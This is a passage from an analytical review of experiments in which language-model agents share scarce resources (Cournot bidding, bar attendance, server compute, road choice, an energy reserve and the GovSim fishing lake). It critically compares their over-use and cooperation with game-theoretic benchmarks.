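We can also read the price as a delay that grows with total use. Over-use then destroys value, unlike high bids in the Kelly mechanism. With two agents and b = 15, each buys 5 at the Nash equilibrium and gets a payoff of 25. At the joint optimum, each buys 3.75 and gets 28.1, so the efficiency ratio is 0.89.

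The agents' behaviour depended heavily on the prompt.

| What the prompt asked for | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| The highest payoff in this round only | Chose best replies and converged to the Nash equilibrium |
| The highest total over all rounds | Changed their choices slowly, with results that depended on their random first moves |
| A high payoff, with no mention of the number of rounds | Wavered between short-term and long-term play |
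| The highest total over ten rounds, with advice on cooperating | Cut their bids and approached the joint optimum |

Most of the strategy came from the advice in the last row, which was to aim for low bids because all agents gain if they cut their bids together, to signal with a bid far below the equilibrium, and to match low bids and punish high ones. The agents only had to decide how low to bid and when.

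They did this sensibly. In one game, agent 1 bid 0.1 while agent 2 bid 0.2. Agent 1 calculated that its payoff had risen from 0.50 to 0.57 despite its smaller share, and it kept its bid at 0.1 so that agent 2 might match it. This shows that the model can carry out a cooperative strategy, but it is weak evidence that agents would find one unaided. The prompt that set a long horizon without the advice tests that better, and it did not reliably lead to cooperation.

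### A payoff fitted to the agents' choices

Yao and colleagues summarise the agents' behaviour with a fitted payoff:

Vᵢ = πᵢ + θᵢ Σ π̂ⱼ − (γᵢ/2) Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)², with both sums over the other agents.

Here πᵢ is the agent's own payoff and π̂ⱼ is its estimate of agent j's. The trust parameter θ is the weight the agent gives to the others' payoffs, so an agent with θ = 0 is selfish and one with θ = 1 cares about the total payoff. The parity parameter γ penalises an agent for using a different amount of the resource from the others. Agents usually estimated the others' payoffs by assuming that everyone valued the resource as they did.

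In the Cournot game with b = 15, we can recover agent 1's trust from its choices. Setting the derivative of V₁ to zero, with γ = 0, gives

θ₁ = (15 − 2x₁ − x₂)/x₂.

Both agents started at the equilibrium amount of 5. Agent 1 dropped to 4 in the second round, which implies a trust of 0.4 if it expected agent 2 to stay at 5. By the fifth round, both agents had reached 3.75, the joint optimum, and their fitted trust was 1.

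The word "trust" may overstate what the fitted value measures, though. Agent 1 bought 3.75 in each of rounds three to five, yet its fitted trust rose from 0.5 to 0.875 to 1 because agent 2 was cutting back. An agent that had calculated the joint optimum and stuck to it would show the same rise.

The paper also proposes a rule for how trust changes, which multiplies three factors that depend on whether the agent can observe the others individually, what fraction of the rounds remains, and whether another agent has just over-used the resource. In a ten-round game, the rule limits trust to at most 0.6 in round five and 0.2 in round nine. The fitted values were 1 and 0.6, so the rule is at best a rough description.

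The agents responded to betrayal and to the end of the game. When the experimenters made the opponent take 5.625, its most profitable reply to 3.75, agent 1 raised its amount to 5. When the opponent then cut back to 2.5, agent 1 returned to 3.75. Yao and colleagues read the increase to 5 as punishment and fit it with a parity parameter of 1. But 5 is also the equilibrium amount, so the agent may just have stopped cooperating. Near the end of the game, agent 1 bought 4.5 in round nine and 5.25, a selfish best reply, in the last round.

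Cooperation also ended abruptly when one agent valued the resource much more than the other. Yao and colleagues attribute this to a limit on how much an agent will sacrifice for parity, but self-interest alone could explain it. Suppose agent 1 values a unit at 15 and agent 2 values it at less. If both buy equal amounts, agent 1's payoff is at most 28.1. Agent 1 earns more than this at the Nash equilibrium once agent 2's value falls below about 14.1, because agent 2 then buys less and the price drops.

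With more than two agents, cooperation worked only if each agent could see the others' individual choices. Yao and colleagues report that agents that saw only totals acted "somewhat erratically", but give no figures. They consider this irrational because an agent's payoff depends only on its own choice and the total. But these agents also didn't know how many others there were, so they couldn't work out their share of the joint optimum, which is a total of 7.5 for b = 15. Because they saw only totals, they also couldn't tell which agents to match or punish. The failure may therefore be due more to missing information than to a built-in sense of fairness.

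### Seven small models and a coin

In the experiments by Johnson, seven agents repeatedly decided whether to try for one of C places. They ran on old models with 124 to 410 million parameters, such as GPT-2, which are tiny by current standards. Each agent made its decision in three steps:

1. The model read how many agents had tried in recent rounds, as a string of digits such as "3,1,2,4,", and assigned a probability to each possible next digit.
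2. Code outside the model added up the probabilities of the digits from 0 to C. The sum, m, was the forecast probability that demand would not exceed capacity.
3. The agent tried with probability pm + (1 − p)(1 − m), where p was its disposition.

An agent with p = 1 follows the forecast, one with p = 0 does the opposite, and one with p = 0.5 ignores the forecast and chooses at random with equal odds. Reinforcement learning changed only p, in small random steps, and left the model itself unchanged. In the most elaborate population, additional code outside the model sorted agents with similar dispositions into groups, which Johnson calls tribes. The experiments therefore test hand-written rules for learning and grouping at least as much as language models.

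Johnson compared five populations: agents that flip a weighted coin and try to use the resource with probability C/7, where C is the capacity; identical models with learning; diverse models without learning; diverse models with learning; and diverse models with both learning and grouping. The results for the first two come from calculations. For the others, Johnson ran 20 random seeds of 500 rounds at each capacity from 1 to 6. When capacity was below about half the number of agents, the coin-flipping agents had the least overload and the identical learners had the most. Above half, the diverse learners did best, with almost no overload.

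With one place, the population with groups overloaded the resource in 91.5 per cent of rounds, compared with 26 per cent for the coins. If all seven agents used the same equilibrium probability under Johnson's payoffs, about 0.18, they would overload it in 37 per cent of rounds. The population with groups was therefore far from both this equilibrium and the best use of the resource.

Agents that followed the forecast nevertheless won 84.2 per cent of the time. Johnson presents this as individuals profiting while the group fails, but an agent also "wins" by holding back when the resource is overloaded. Only 8.5 per cent of rounds had no overload, so these agents could have won by using the resource in at most that share of rounds, and about nine in ten of their wins came from holding back.

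The comparison with the coins is also uneven. Setting a coin to C/7 requires knowing the capacity and the number of agents. The agents knew neither, so a fair coin is a more natural baseline. The table shows how often seven agents using each kind of coin would overload the resource.

| Places | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin set to C/7 | 26% | 32% | 35% | 36% | 36% | 34% |
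| Fair coin | 94% | 77% | 50% | 23% | 6% | 1% |

The two rows cross between three and four places, as do Johnson's populations. Johnson notes that in the population with groups, about three or four agents tried in each round even when there was room for more. Seven agents flipping fair coins would also make 3.5 attempts on average whatever the capacity, which is too many for one place and too few to fill five. The crossover can therefore be explained without intelligence or tribes.

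Grouping had its own effect on overload. With 15 agents, it lowered overload by 11.9 percentage points when there were six places and raised it by 8.9 points when there were ten. Seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and one loner, which kept all seven from trying for a place at once. But the split kept demand close to half the population even when there was room for more.

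Johnson recommends "identical cheap firmware" for seven electric cars that share two charging stations, but this is good advice only if the firmware makes each car try to charge at random, with probability 2/7. When places were scarce, identical models that learn performed worst.

### Larger models that know the numbers

In a companion study, *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, the agents did know the capacity and the number of agents. The study covers 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds, with three or four agents and one or two places. With four agents and two places, a group of large models (GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5 per cent of rounds. Smaller models from the same companies overloaded it in 53.8 per cent. Agents that each decided by flipping a fair coin would have done so in 31 per cent.

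According to the study, other conditions also varied between the runs with large and small models, so it doesn't establish that larger models are worse. The coins are also a misleading standard for agents whose prompt told them to maximise their own payoffs. With these payoffs, which are the same as Johnson's, the symmetric Nash equilibrium is for each of the four agents to try with a probability of about 0.65, which leads to overload in 57 per cent of rounds. The smaller models were therefore close to the equilibrium overload rate, and the large ones exceeded it.

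Short personality descriptions in the prompt had a larger effect than model size. With three agents and one place, the equilibrium overload rate is 50 per cent. Groups of cautious agents overloaded the resource in 25 per cent of rounds, contrarians in 70 per cent, agents that expected recent patterns to continue in 81 per cent, and optimists in 89 per cent.

The study blames much of the overload on agents that reason alike. If N agents each try with probability p and every pair of decisions has correlation ρ, the variance of total demand is

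Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With four agents, a correlation of 0.5 between their decisions multiplies the variance of total demand by 2.5, which makes overload more likely when average demand equals capacity. But the agents' decisions in the personality experiments were almost uncorrelated by the study's own measure. A simpler explanation for the overload is that the agents tried to use the resource too often. If three independent agents each try 80 per cent of the time, they will overload a resource with room for one in 90 per cent of rounds.

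The choice of remedy depends on this distinction. Making agents more varied can reduce correlation, but it won't help if they all want the resource nearly all the time. Measuring correlation from round to round also won't show that every agent has the same high demand.

An algorithm sorted the agents in this study into three "tribes" afterwards, based on their behaviour. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't form these groups themselves. Almost half of the 154 agents tried for a place in about 85 per cent of rounds and rarely got one. Another quarter tried in only 20 per cent of rounds, and their longest waits for a place averaged 73.5 rounds. No type resembled an agent that tries steadily at the rate C/N.

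*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) similarly concludes from earlier studies that language models struggle to carry out randomised strategies without outside help. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* recommends a simple form of help, in which the model chooses the probability of trying and ordinary software draws the random number.

### Asking for too much computing power

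The server experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* needs no randomness, because all five agents can succeed by making the same modest request. The server can supply 20 teraflops, a measure of computing speed, and each agent requests between 2 and 8. If the total, X, exceeds 20, an agent that requests x gets only

x(20/X)².

If all five agents request 4, each gets 4. If one requests 8 instead, it gets 5.6 and the others get 2.8 each. If all five request 8, each gets 2, and half of the server's computing power is wasted. An agent's allocation rises with its request as long as it asks for no more than the other four combined, which the limits on requests guarantee. Requesting 8 is therefore the best choice for a selfish agent whatever the others do, and the game is a five-player Prisoner's Dilemma.

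The experiment compared three prompts, with three repetitions of five rounds each. One prioritized an agent's own task over avoiding cuts, one reversed the order, and one set no priority. The last two led to smaller cuts, but the agents did not avoid cuts altogether under any of the prompts, even though they received a report on allocations and cuts after each round. Some agents kept their requests high and relied on the others to reduce theirs.

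The paper concludes that better prompts are not enough, which is plausible for this server. But the rule that cuts allocations is also part of the problem. Under max-min sharing, five agents that each requested 8 would still get 4, and no capacity would be wasted.

In another experiment in the paper, three agents shared a processor with 20 cheap hours, and each needed 6 hours for the first stage of a job and 4 for the second. An agent that finished a stage could move another agent to the front of the queue. The initial order was A, B, C. In four of six trials, A moved C ahead of B, and C often moved A up in return. When these moves were free, A and C tended to finish both stages, which left no cheap hours for B.

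The paper counts this as a monopolisation failure, but the alliance completed two jobs, the most that 20 hours allow. In the original order, all three agents would have finished the first stage, and none would have had enough hours left for the second. The alliance was unfair to B in how it divided the gain, but it did not waste capacity.

### Fifty copies on two roads

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on similar models. In its experiment, 50 copies of GPT-5.4-mini chose repeatedly between two identical roads. A road with n drivers takes 20 + 80n/50 minutes, so the average is 60 minutes when the drivers split equally and close to 100 when nearly all take the same road. If each driver chose by flipping a fair coin, the average would be 60.8 minutes.

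All the agents saw their own recent travel times and were always prompted to consider how others might react. The experiment varied only the daily message sent to all of them.

| Daily message | Average time, minutes | Average share choosing the road that was emptier the day before |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 96% |
| Yesterday's times on both roads | 71 | 69% |
| A tip naming the emptier road | 64 | 54% |
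| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 | 4% |

Without a message, almost all the agents switched roads every day, so the crowd moved back and forth. With the warning, almost all of them avoided the emptier road because they expected a crowd there, so it stayed nearly empty. At a split of 47 to 3, a driver on the crowded road takes 95 minutes but would take 26 if no one else switched. This imbalance is far from a Nash equilibrium, yet it lasted for all 100 rounds of the longest runs. The few agents that took the emptier road usually went back to the crowded one the next day.

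Ezaki and colleagues separate two sources of delay. If f is the share of agents that choose the previously emptier road, the average travel time is

60 + 160[(f̄ − 1/2)² + Var(f)],

where f̄ is the average of f over time. With the warning, f̄ is 0.04, and the first term alone adds 34 minutes. With the tip alone, f̄ is 0.54, so this term adds less than a minute and variation from day to day adds about 4.

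Giving agents different messages reduced the average travel time. In groups of 20 copies of the model, the average was 65 minutes when five were warned and the other 15 saw yesterday's times, compared with 71 when nobody got the warning and 95 when everyone did. Agents with the times leaned towards the emptier road and agents with the warning avoided it, so their biases partly cancelled. A coordinator could therefore reduce crowding without changing the model, but would have to find the right mix of messages by experiment.

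The extreme crowding did not occur in every model. The warning added only about 3 minutes to the average time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. More reasoning can apparently either reduce crowding or cause it. Turning on reasoning in GPT-5.4-mini reduced the average time under the warning from 91.5 minutes to between 70 and 75. But agents using the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even with the tip alone and averaged 92 minutes.

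Groups of 20 people averaged about 62 minutes with the same warning. Some people consistently followed it and others consistently went against it, which may explain the even split. When five people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided, and averaged 44 minutes while the agents averaged 80. A firm that sends copies of one model into a mixed market may therefore lose to competitors who can predict them, even if the market as a whole works fairly well.

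### When acting alike helps

Expecting others to reason as they do can lead agents both to cooperate in the Cournot game and to crowd the roads. In the Cournot game, two agents that expect to make the same choice can both settle on 3.75, the joint optimum. On the roads, the best outcome requires half of the agents to do the opposite of the other half, so the same expectation doesn't help them decide who should go where.

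| Study | What the best outcome requires | What agents see | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Equal restraint | Each other's choices | 10 | Near the joint optimum, with advice |
| *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* | Equal restraint | Reports on allocations and cuts | 5 | Requests above capacity |
| Johnson | Different actions | Past number of attempts | 500 | 91.5% overload with one place and groups |
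| *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* | Different actions | Past number of attempts, capacity and number of agents | 30–100 | 54–73% overload with four agents |
| Ezaki and colleagues | Different actions | Own travel times and a shared message | 60 | 64–96 minutes, against a best of 60 |

The first two rows show that agents may not cooperate even when the best outcome has them all act equally. The agents of Yao and colleagues had advice, ten rounds and a clear view of each other's choices, which let them reward restraint. The server agents had no such advice and only five rounds. In their game, a lone agent could also gain 39 per cent immediately by breaking the agreement and over-using the resource, compared with about 13 per cent in the Cournot game.

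Longer play did not solve the problem in the other three studies. Patient agents could in principle take turns, but an agent that sees only how many others tried to use the resource cannot tell whose turn it is. It could tell if it saw which agents had used the resource, or if each agent had a number in a rota. More information about the crowd may not help. When Ezaki and colleagues added yesterday's travel times to the tip, the average travel time rose from 64 to 80 minutes.

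This explanation fits the results, but none of the studies tested it by varying visibility, horizon and the type of game with a single model, and the models they used range from GPT-2 to recent commercial systems. A useful experiment would have Gemini agents share a single place for ten rounds, with some groups shown only totals and others shown each agent's choices. If visibility matters as much as the comparison suggests, the groups that see each agent's choices should learn to take turns more often.

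## What learned agents do with a resource that can run out

To judge how well learned agents manage a shared stock, we need to compare its path over time with the paths that the cooperative and non-cooperative solutions predict. The stock's level alone is not enough, because a stock that starts high may also fall under the cooperative solution, and a steady stock may mean that the agents are leaving a lot unused.

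### Comparing three paths

The test takes four steps:

1. Write down how the stock changes, what each agent can do and what payoff it receives.
2. Compute the path of the stock under the joint optimum.
3. Compute its path at a self-interested equilibrium. Do this for several discount factors, because nobody knows beforehand how patient a learned agent will seem.
4. Run the agents several times from the same starting stock and record each path.

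If the joint optimum preserves the stock, the other two paths suggest where a problem lies.

| Self-interested equilibrium | Learned agents | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Preserves the stock | Preserve it | Self-interest is enough to explain the restraint |
| Preserves the stock | Run it down | The agents plan badly, lack information or have a different objective |
| Runs the stock down | Preserve it | The agents hold back more than self-interest requires, and may stop if others exploit them |
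| Runs the stock down | Run it down | The incentives are enough to explain the over-use |

The equilibrium is usually the hardest path to compute. In empirical game-theoretic analysis, the analyst picks a few candidate policies, simulates the resource under combinations of them, tabulates the payoffs and solves the table for a Nash equilibrium. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who ran the energy experiment, then search for a policy outside the table that would give one agent a higher payoff. They add it, solve the larger table and repeat until the search finds no gain above about 5 per cent.

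They summarise each path by its reserve gap, the average shortfall below the level at which the reserve regrows fastest. If S* is that level (half of the current capacity) and Sₜ is what the reserve holds at the end of night t, the gap over T rounds is

(1/T) Σ max(0, S* − Sₜ)/S*.

A reserve that spends 12 rounds at S* and then 12 rounds empty has a gap of 0.5. So does one that spends all 24 rounds at half of S*, even though it still has energy left at the end. The gap also ignores anything above S*, so it would be zero for agents that never used the reserve. Heavy use wears out the reserve and lowers its capacity, which also lowers S* and makes the gap look smaller than it should. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore also report lost capacity and the energy that agents had to buy from the utility grid.

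### Four prosumers and a reserve

The experiment used GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. Each run put four copies of one model through 24 rounds, starting with the reserve half full at 30 kWh. Each model had ten runs in each of six conditions, for 180 runs in all.

In four conditions, the group's nightly shortfall was 11 kWh and only the reserve's renewal rate varied. The fifth had faster renewal but a shortfall of 16.2 kWh, and the sixth repeated one of the scarce conditions with more reasoning. The table's columns give the shortfall as a multiple of the fastest possible renewal, and its entries are reserve gaps.

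| | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2, fast renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Joint optimum, discount factor 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-interested, discount factor 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-interested, discount factor 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.19 |

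The change at the threshold is sharp. For each model, every run at 1.1 had a larger gap than every run at 1.0. At 1.2 with the usual renewal, the reserve was practically empty at the end of a night in 29 of the 30 runs, and at least 93 per cent of the grid energy came in the second half of the run.

Restraint would have required only a small cut in consumption. At 1.2, the reserve can replace about 9 kWh a night and the group lacks 11 kWh, so the group has to do without about 2 kWh. Each agent could have managed this by switching off roughly half a kilowatt-hour a night, out of 3 kWh of flexible demand. Over the whole run, the group would have given up no more than 50 kWh.

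Grok's agents drew on the reserve until it ran out around round 14. In the remaining rounds they were short by about 110 kWh and bought only 28 from the grid, so they must have switched off about 80 kWh of demand, cutting back only after the reserve was empty. The benchmarks' payoff formula deducts grid energy in full and switched-off demand at half. By that formula and without discounting, over-use lowered the group's payoff by about 70, while restraint would have lowered it by at most 25.

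### Impatience, or no planning at all

The weight on a payoff halves every 13.5 rounds with a discount factor of 0.95, and every 6.6 rounds with a factor of 0.90. In the two main scarce conditions, GPT's gaps match those of self-interested players with discount factors between 0.91 and 0.92. Gemini's match factors between 0.90 and 0.91, and Grok's match a factor near 0.90. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the groups behave like impatient optimisers. They add that this describes the path of the reserve and does not estimate a discount rate inside the model.

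Grok's results also fit an even simpler rule, in which each agent stores all its surplus, switches nothing off and requests whatever it still lacks. Under the experiment's equations, this rule gives gaps of about 0.36, 0.58 and 0.72 in the three scarce conditions, the same as Grok's, and a gap of zero in the two conditions without scarcity. The healthy reserve in those two conditions is therefore not evidence of restraint, because renewal covers all or nearly all of what the agents lack.

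In the two main scarce conditions, the rule's gaps also equal those of the self-interested equilibrium at a discount factor of 0.90. At that discount factor, self-interested players apparently no longer hold back at all, so making them less patient could hardly raise the gap further. Grok's match with 0.90 is therefore consistent with any discount factor of 0.90 or lower, including no look-ahead at all.

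GPT and Gemini held back somewhat, and their reserves emptied around rounds 20 and 17 on average, but no single discount factor describes them either. With fast renewal, the self-interested gap at a discount factor of 0.90 is only 0.19, and both models had gaps more than three times as large. GPT's agents would have to be moderately impatient in one condition and much more impatient in the other. Both models seem better described as covering tonight's demand first, with some unsystematic saving, than as having a fixed rate of impatience.

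In the first 12 rounds, Gemini's agents requested about 13.6 kWh a night. They would have been only 11 kWh short if they had stored all their surplus, so some of it must have gone elsewhere, probably into the reserve, which loses 5 per cent of every contribution. Their requests therefore overstate how much they took, net of what they contributed.

The groups did worse than patient, self-interested agents would be expected to do. If the benchmarks are right, the incentives did not make this outcome inevitable, and agents that were better at securing their own supply would have preserved the reserve even without caring about one another.

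### How fair the comparison is

The benchmark calculations use the exact renewal law, which the agents did not have. Their prompt described renewal as "more inflow when the reserve has room, none when it is full", which is true only while the reserve is more than half full. Below half, renewal slows as the reserve empties, and every run started at exactly half. An agent that relied on this description could expect heavy use to speed up renewal. The prompt also included the expected inflow for the current round and a warning that heavy use lowers future capacity. But the agents saw no record of earlier rounds, so they could not notice that the inflow was shrinking.

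This seriously weakens the case for blaming the result on the models' impatience. The agents may differ from the benchmark partly because they have different information. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that partial understanding of how the resource renews could produce the same path as limited planning or a failure to coordinate. An obvious next experiment would give the agents the correct renewal law and a history of the reserve, first separately and then together.

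A weakness of the benchmark is that its policies do not respond to the level of the reserve. Each policy permanently fixes the fraction of surplus to contribute, the fraction of demand to switch off and the fraction of the remaining need to request. The resulting equilibrium is therefore closer to an open-loop equilibrium than to a feedback equilibrium. Agents that responded to the stock did worse in the shared fund and better in the lake, so we cannot be sure that patient, self-interested agents would preserve the reserve if they could react to it.

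The result may also not extend beyond this setup. Two of the three models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, are reduced versions of larger ones, and all the runs used one basic prompt. The benchmarks have no end date, but the runs lasted 24 rounds, though the agents did not know this. Every group was made up of identical copies of one model, which should have made restraint easier, because copies that expect to choose alike can settle on the joint plan. Mixed groups would not have had this option, and the experiment did not test them.

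### More reasoning

In the sixth condition, the models reasoned at greater length, with the shortfall at 1.2 times the fastest renewal. Gemini's gap fell from 0.46 to 0.10, GPT's rose from 0.39 to 0.46, possibly by chance, and Grok's stayed at 0.58. The average path still fell below the level of fastest renewal for all three models. Longer reasoning therefore removed most of the problem for Gemini but is not a general remedy.

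Similarly, *Corrupted by Reasoning: Reasoning Language Models Become Free-Riders in Public Goods Games* (Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) reports that reasoning models come to benefit from what others provide without contributing themselves. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite it as evidence that stronger reasoning does not reliably produce cooperation.

The payoffs help to explain why. In the version of the public-goods game that Willis and colleagues use, each agent has one unit to keep or contribute, and the game doubles the contributions and splits them equally among the agents. In a group of four, an agent that contributes its unit gets back 2/4 = 0.5 from it, so an agent that cares only about its own payoff in that round should keep it. Better reasoning leads such an agent to free-ride, whereas in the energy reserve, according to the benchmark, it should lead a patient agent to show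 restraint. A coordinator who wants to know whether a reasoning model will cooperate should therefore first work out what self-interest recommends in that game. The payoffs do not explain why extra reasoning helped Gemini and not the other two, since all three played the same game.

### GovSim and its fishing lake

Researchers studied learned agents in commons games before language models could play them. In *A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model of Common-Pool Resource Appropriation* (2017), Pérolat and colleagues used reinforcement learners, which learn by trial and error from the rewards they receive. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Resources Allocation Optimization* (Hady, Hu and colleagues, 2025) surveys the use of such learners to allocate energy, bandwidth and computing power. A language model starts a game with tendencies from its training on text, and during the game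 it usually learns only what its prompt or memory records. Results from one kind of agent may therefore not apply to the other.

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced GovSim, the standard commons test for language models, in *Cooperate or Collapse*. They followed Pérolat and colleagues in judging a group by several measures, because no single number captures how a group uses a stock. In one scenario, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. The fish stock collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left, and a run lasts at most 12 months. Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic, one with a pasture and the other with a river that factories pollute.

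If the lake holds h tons and the group catches x, the lake recovers fully when 2(h − x) ≥ h, so the group can sustainably catch at most h/2. From a full lake, this is 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent. The table gives results for some of the models, averaged over the three scenarios with five runs each. Efficiency is the total catch as a share of 12 × 50 = 600 tons.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months | Efficiency |
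|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 | 55% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 | 49% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 6.6 | 52% |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 | 26% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0% | 1.0 | 17% |

The last row describes groups that emptied the resource in the first month. They got 100 tons when they could have had 600.

Piatti and colleagues also report the share of individual actions that exceed the sustainable level. This share is a poor guide to what happens to the stock, because one very greedy agent is enough to destroy it. Llama 3 8B never got past the first month, yet only 20 per cent of its actions counted as over-use, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-4, which lasted almost four months.

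GovSim has no self-interested benchmark, but a rule like the one in the earlier harvest example provides one. Each agent takes 10 tons as long as the lake is full, and everyone scrambles for the rest once it is not. An agent that abandons this rule can take the 60 tons the others leave and gets nothing afterwards. If b is the monthly discount factor and the game has no known end, staying is better when

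10/(1 − b) ≥ 60,

or when b is at least 0.83. Self-interested agents can therefore sustain the lake if they are reasonably patient. But a scramble in the first month is an equilibrium too. A collapse could mean that the agents failed to plan, or that they expected a scramble and were right.

Piatti and colleagues favour the first explanation. They tested the models separately on four skills, such as predicting the stock and calculating the sustainable catch. Scores on these skills correlated strongly with survival in the game (R² between 0.69 and 0.92). When a model had to choose a catch on its own, it picked a sustainable amount at most 30 per cent of the time. This evidence is fairly convincing for the weakest models. For the others, the correlation may only reflect that more capable models are better at most things.

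Average survival also rose by four months when Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory stating that the resource would shrink the next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. They describe this as universalisation, the moral habit of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. However, the sentence also contained the sustainable limit, so the improvement could have come as much from sparing the agents that calculation as from the moral reasoning.

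The agents' restraint was easy to disrupt. When a newcomer that pursued only its own profit joined four established GPT-4o agents, the share of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 53 to 33 per cent, and efficiency fell from 55 to 31 per cent.

### Newer models on the lake

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing scenario with some of the original models and several others. Large models could sustain the fish stock with or without the hint, but smaller ones failed without it. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o were among the best performers, while GPT-4o-mini did badly. In mixed groups, strong models led weaker ones to behave similarly, which is encouraging for systems that combine expensive models with cheap ones. However, the replications used only three runs per setting, so small differences between models mean little.

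The closest evidence for models from 2025 and 2026 is Rehm (2026), *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* The study ran eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, five times each. In its modified game, every agent needs 7 tons a month and drops out for good if it cannot cover this from its catch or savings.

| Supply of fish, with no power to make rules | Runs that lasted 12 rounds | Runs in which nobody starved |
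|---|---|---|
| Ample: 50 tons a round against a need of 35 | 72.5% | 52.5% |
| Just enough on average, but shrinking | 20% | 5% |
| Too little for five agents in the end | 20% | 0% |

The first figure suggests considerable progress, since the 13 models in the main results of Piatti and colleagues averaged only 13 per cent. But Rehm's version may be easier when fish are plentiful, because an agent that catches only the 7 tons it needs will stay below the sustainable 10. In the original game, agents have no such number to follow and must work out a sustainable catch themselves.

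The second row is more troubling because the agents almost never saved enough during the good early rounds, although the supply could just support all five if they did. As in the energy experiment, the groups coped when the resource was plentiful and failed when they had to cut back or save in advance. A test that uses only a plentiful resource would miss this failure.

Other recent studies have changed GovSim, which makes scores hard to compare. *Theory of Scene* (2026) removes the conversation between agents, while *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses groups of three and five agents and varies which agents are connected. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) studies agents with unequal power. A higher survival rate in one of these versions does not show that the models tested there would do better on the original lake.

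### From four agents to hundreds

Running hundreds of language models for many rounds is expensive. Willis and colleagues avoid most of the cost by asking a model once for a strategy in plain English, then having it turn that strategy into a short program. The programs play the game, so groups of 256 are affordable, and a developer can read and test each program before using it. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Half of the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for one that serves the group.

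In their common-pool game, each of n agents takes either S/(2n) or S/n from a stock of size S. If everyone takes the smaller share, the group harvests half the stock, and a stock that started full regrows completely. If everyone takes the larger share, nothing is left. Like feedback rules, the models' programs mostly responded to the stock level rather than to other agents' past actions.

Claude's and GPT's group-minded strategies preserved most of the possible value at every group size. Gemini's did well in groups of four, but groups of 64 made up entirely of its group-minded strategies had a welfare efficiency of only 50 per cent, halfway between the worst and best possible totals.

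Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each choose a model and an attitude and tend to copy users with higher payoffs. When they played in groups of four, 56 per cent ended up with group-minded strategies, and welfare efficiency was 91 per cent. In groups of 64, the figures were 19 and 15 per cent.

Greed spreads much faster by imitation in large groups because a greedy agent gains more there. Suppose one agent takes double in all 20 rounds while the others stay restrained. In a group of four, the stock falls to less than half its full level, and the greedy agent earns only 15 per cent more than it would have with restraint. In a group of 64, the stock barely moves and the agent earns 97 per cent more. Once more than a third of the agents always take double, the stock shrinks towards zero.

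Another advantage of small groups is that some of them, by chance, consist entirely of restrained agents, whose high payoffs attract imitators. This almost never happens in groups of 64.

The results serve more as a warning about incentives than as a forecast. Real users also choose assistants for reasons besides earnings, and they may not know what their neighbours earn. The programs can change during a game only in ways already written into them, and the models wrote them with little reasoning. Still, the energy experiment and most GovSim runs had only four or five agents, so they probably understate how quickly a large population would exhaust a stock.

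### Prompts compared with payoffs

If a group of agents overuses a shared resource, a developer can rewrite the prompt or change what the agents gain from overuse. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2025) compares these approaches in a model of the Amu Darya, a river in Central Asia. Nine farming households along the river decide each year how many fields to irrigate. Water that upstream households use does not reach those downstream or the lake where they all fish.

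In one version, a language model plays each farmer, with a prompt that makes it selfish, altruistic or something in between. In another, the language model proposes a description of the game, an expert turns it into exact payoffs, and a conventional solver finds the Nash equilibrium between each pair of neighbours. The expert can add a Pigouvian tax (a charge for harm to others) that grows with the pair's combined irrigation. The table shows the households' budgets after 100 simulated years.

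| How farmers decide | Poorest household | Richest household |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 with a selfish prompt | −7,133 | 2,850 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with an altruistic prompt | −1,204 | 1,638 |
| Solver, no tax | −246 | 3,310 |
| Solver, moderate tax | 4,042 | 4,620 |

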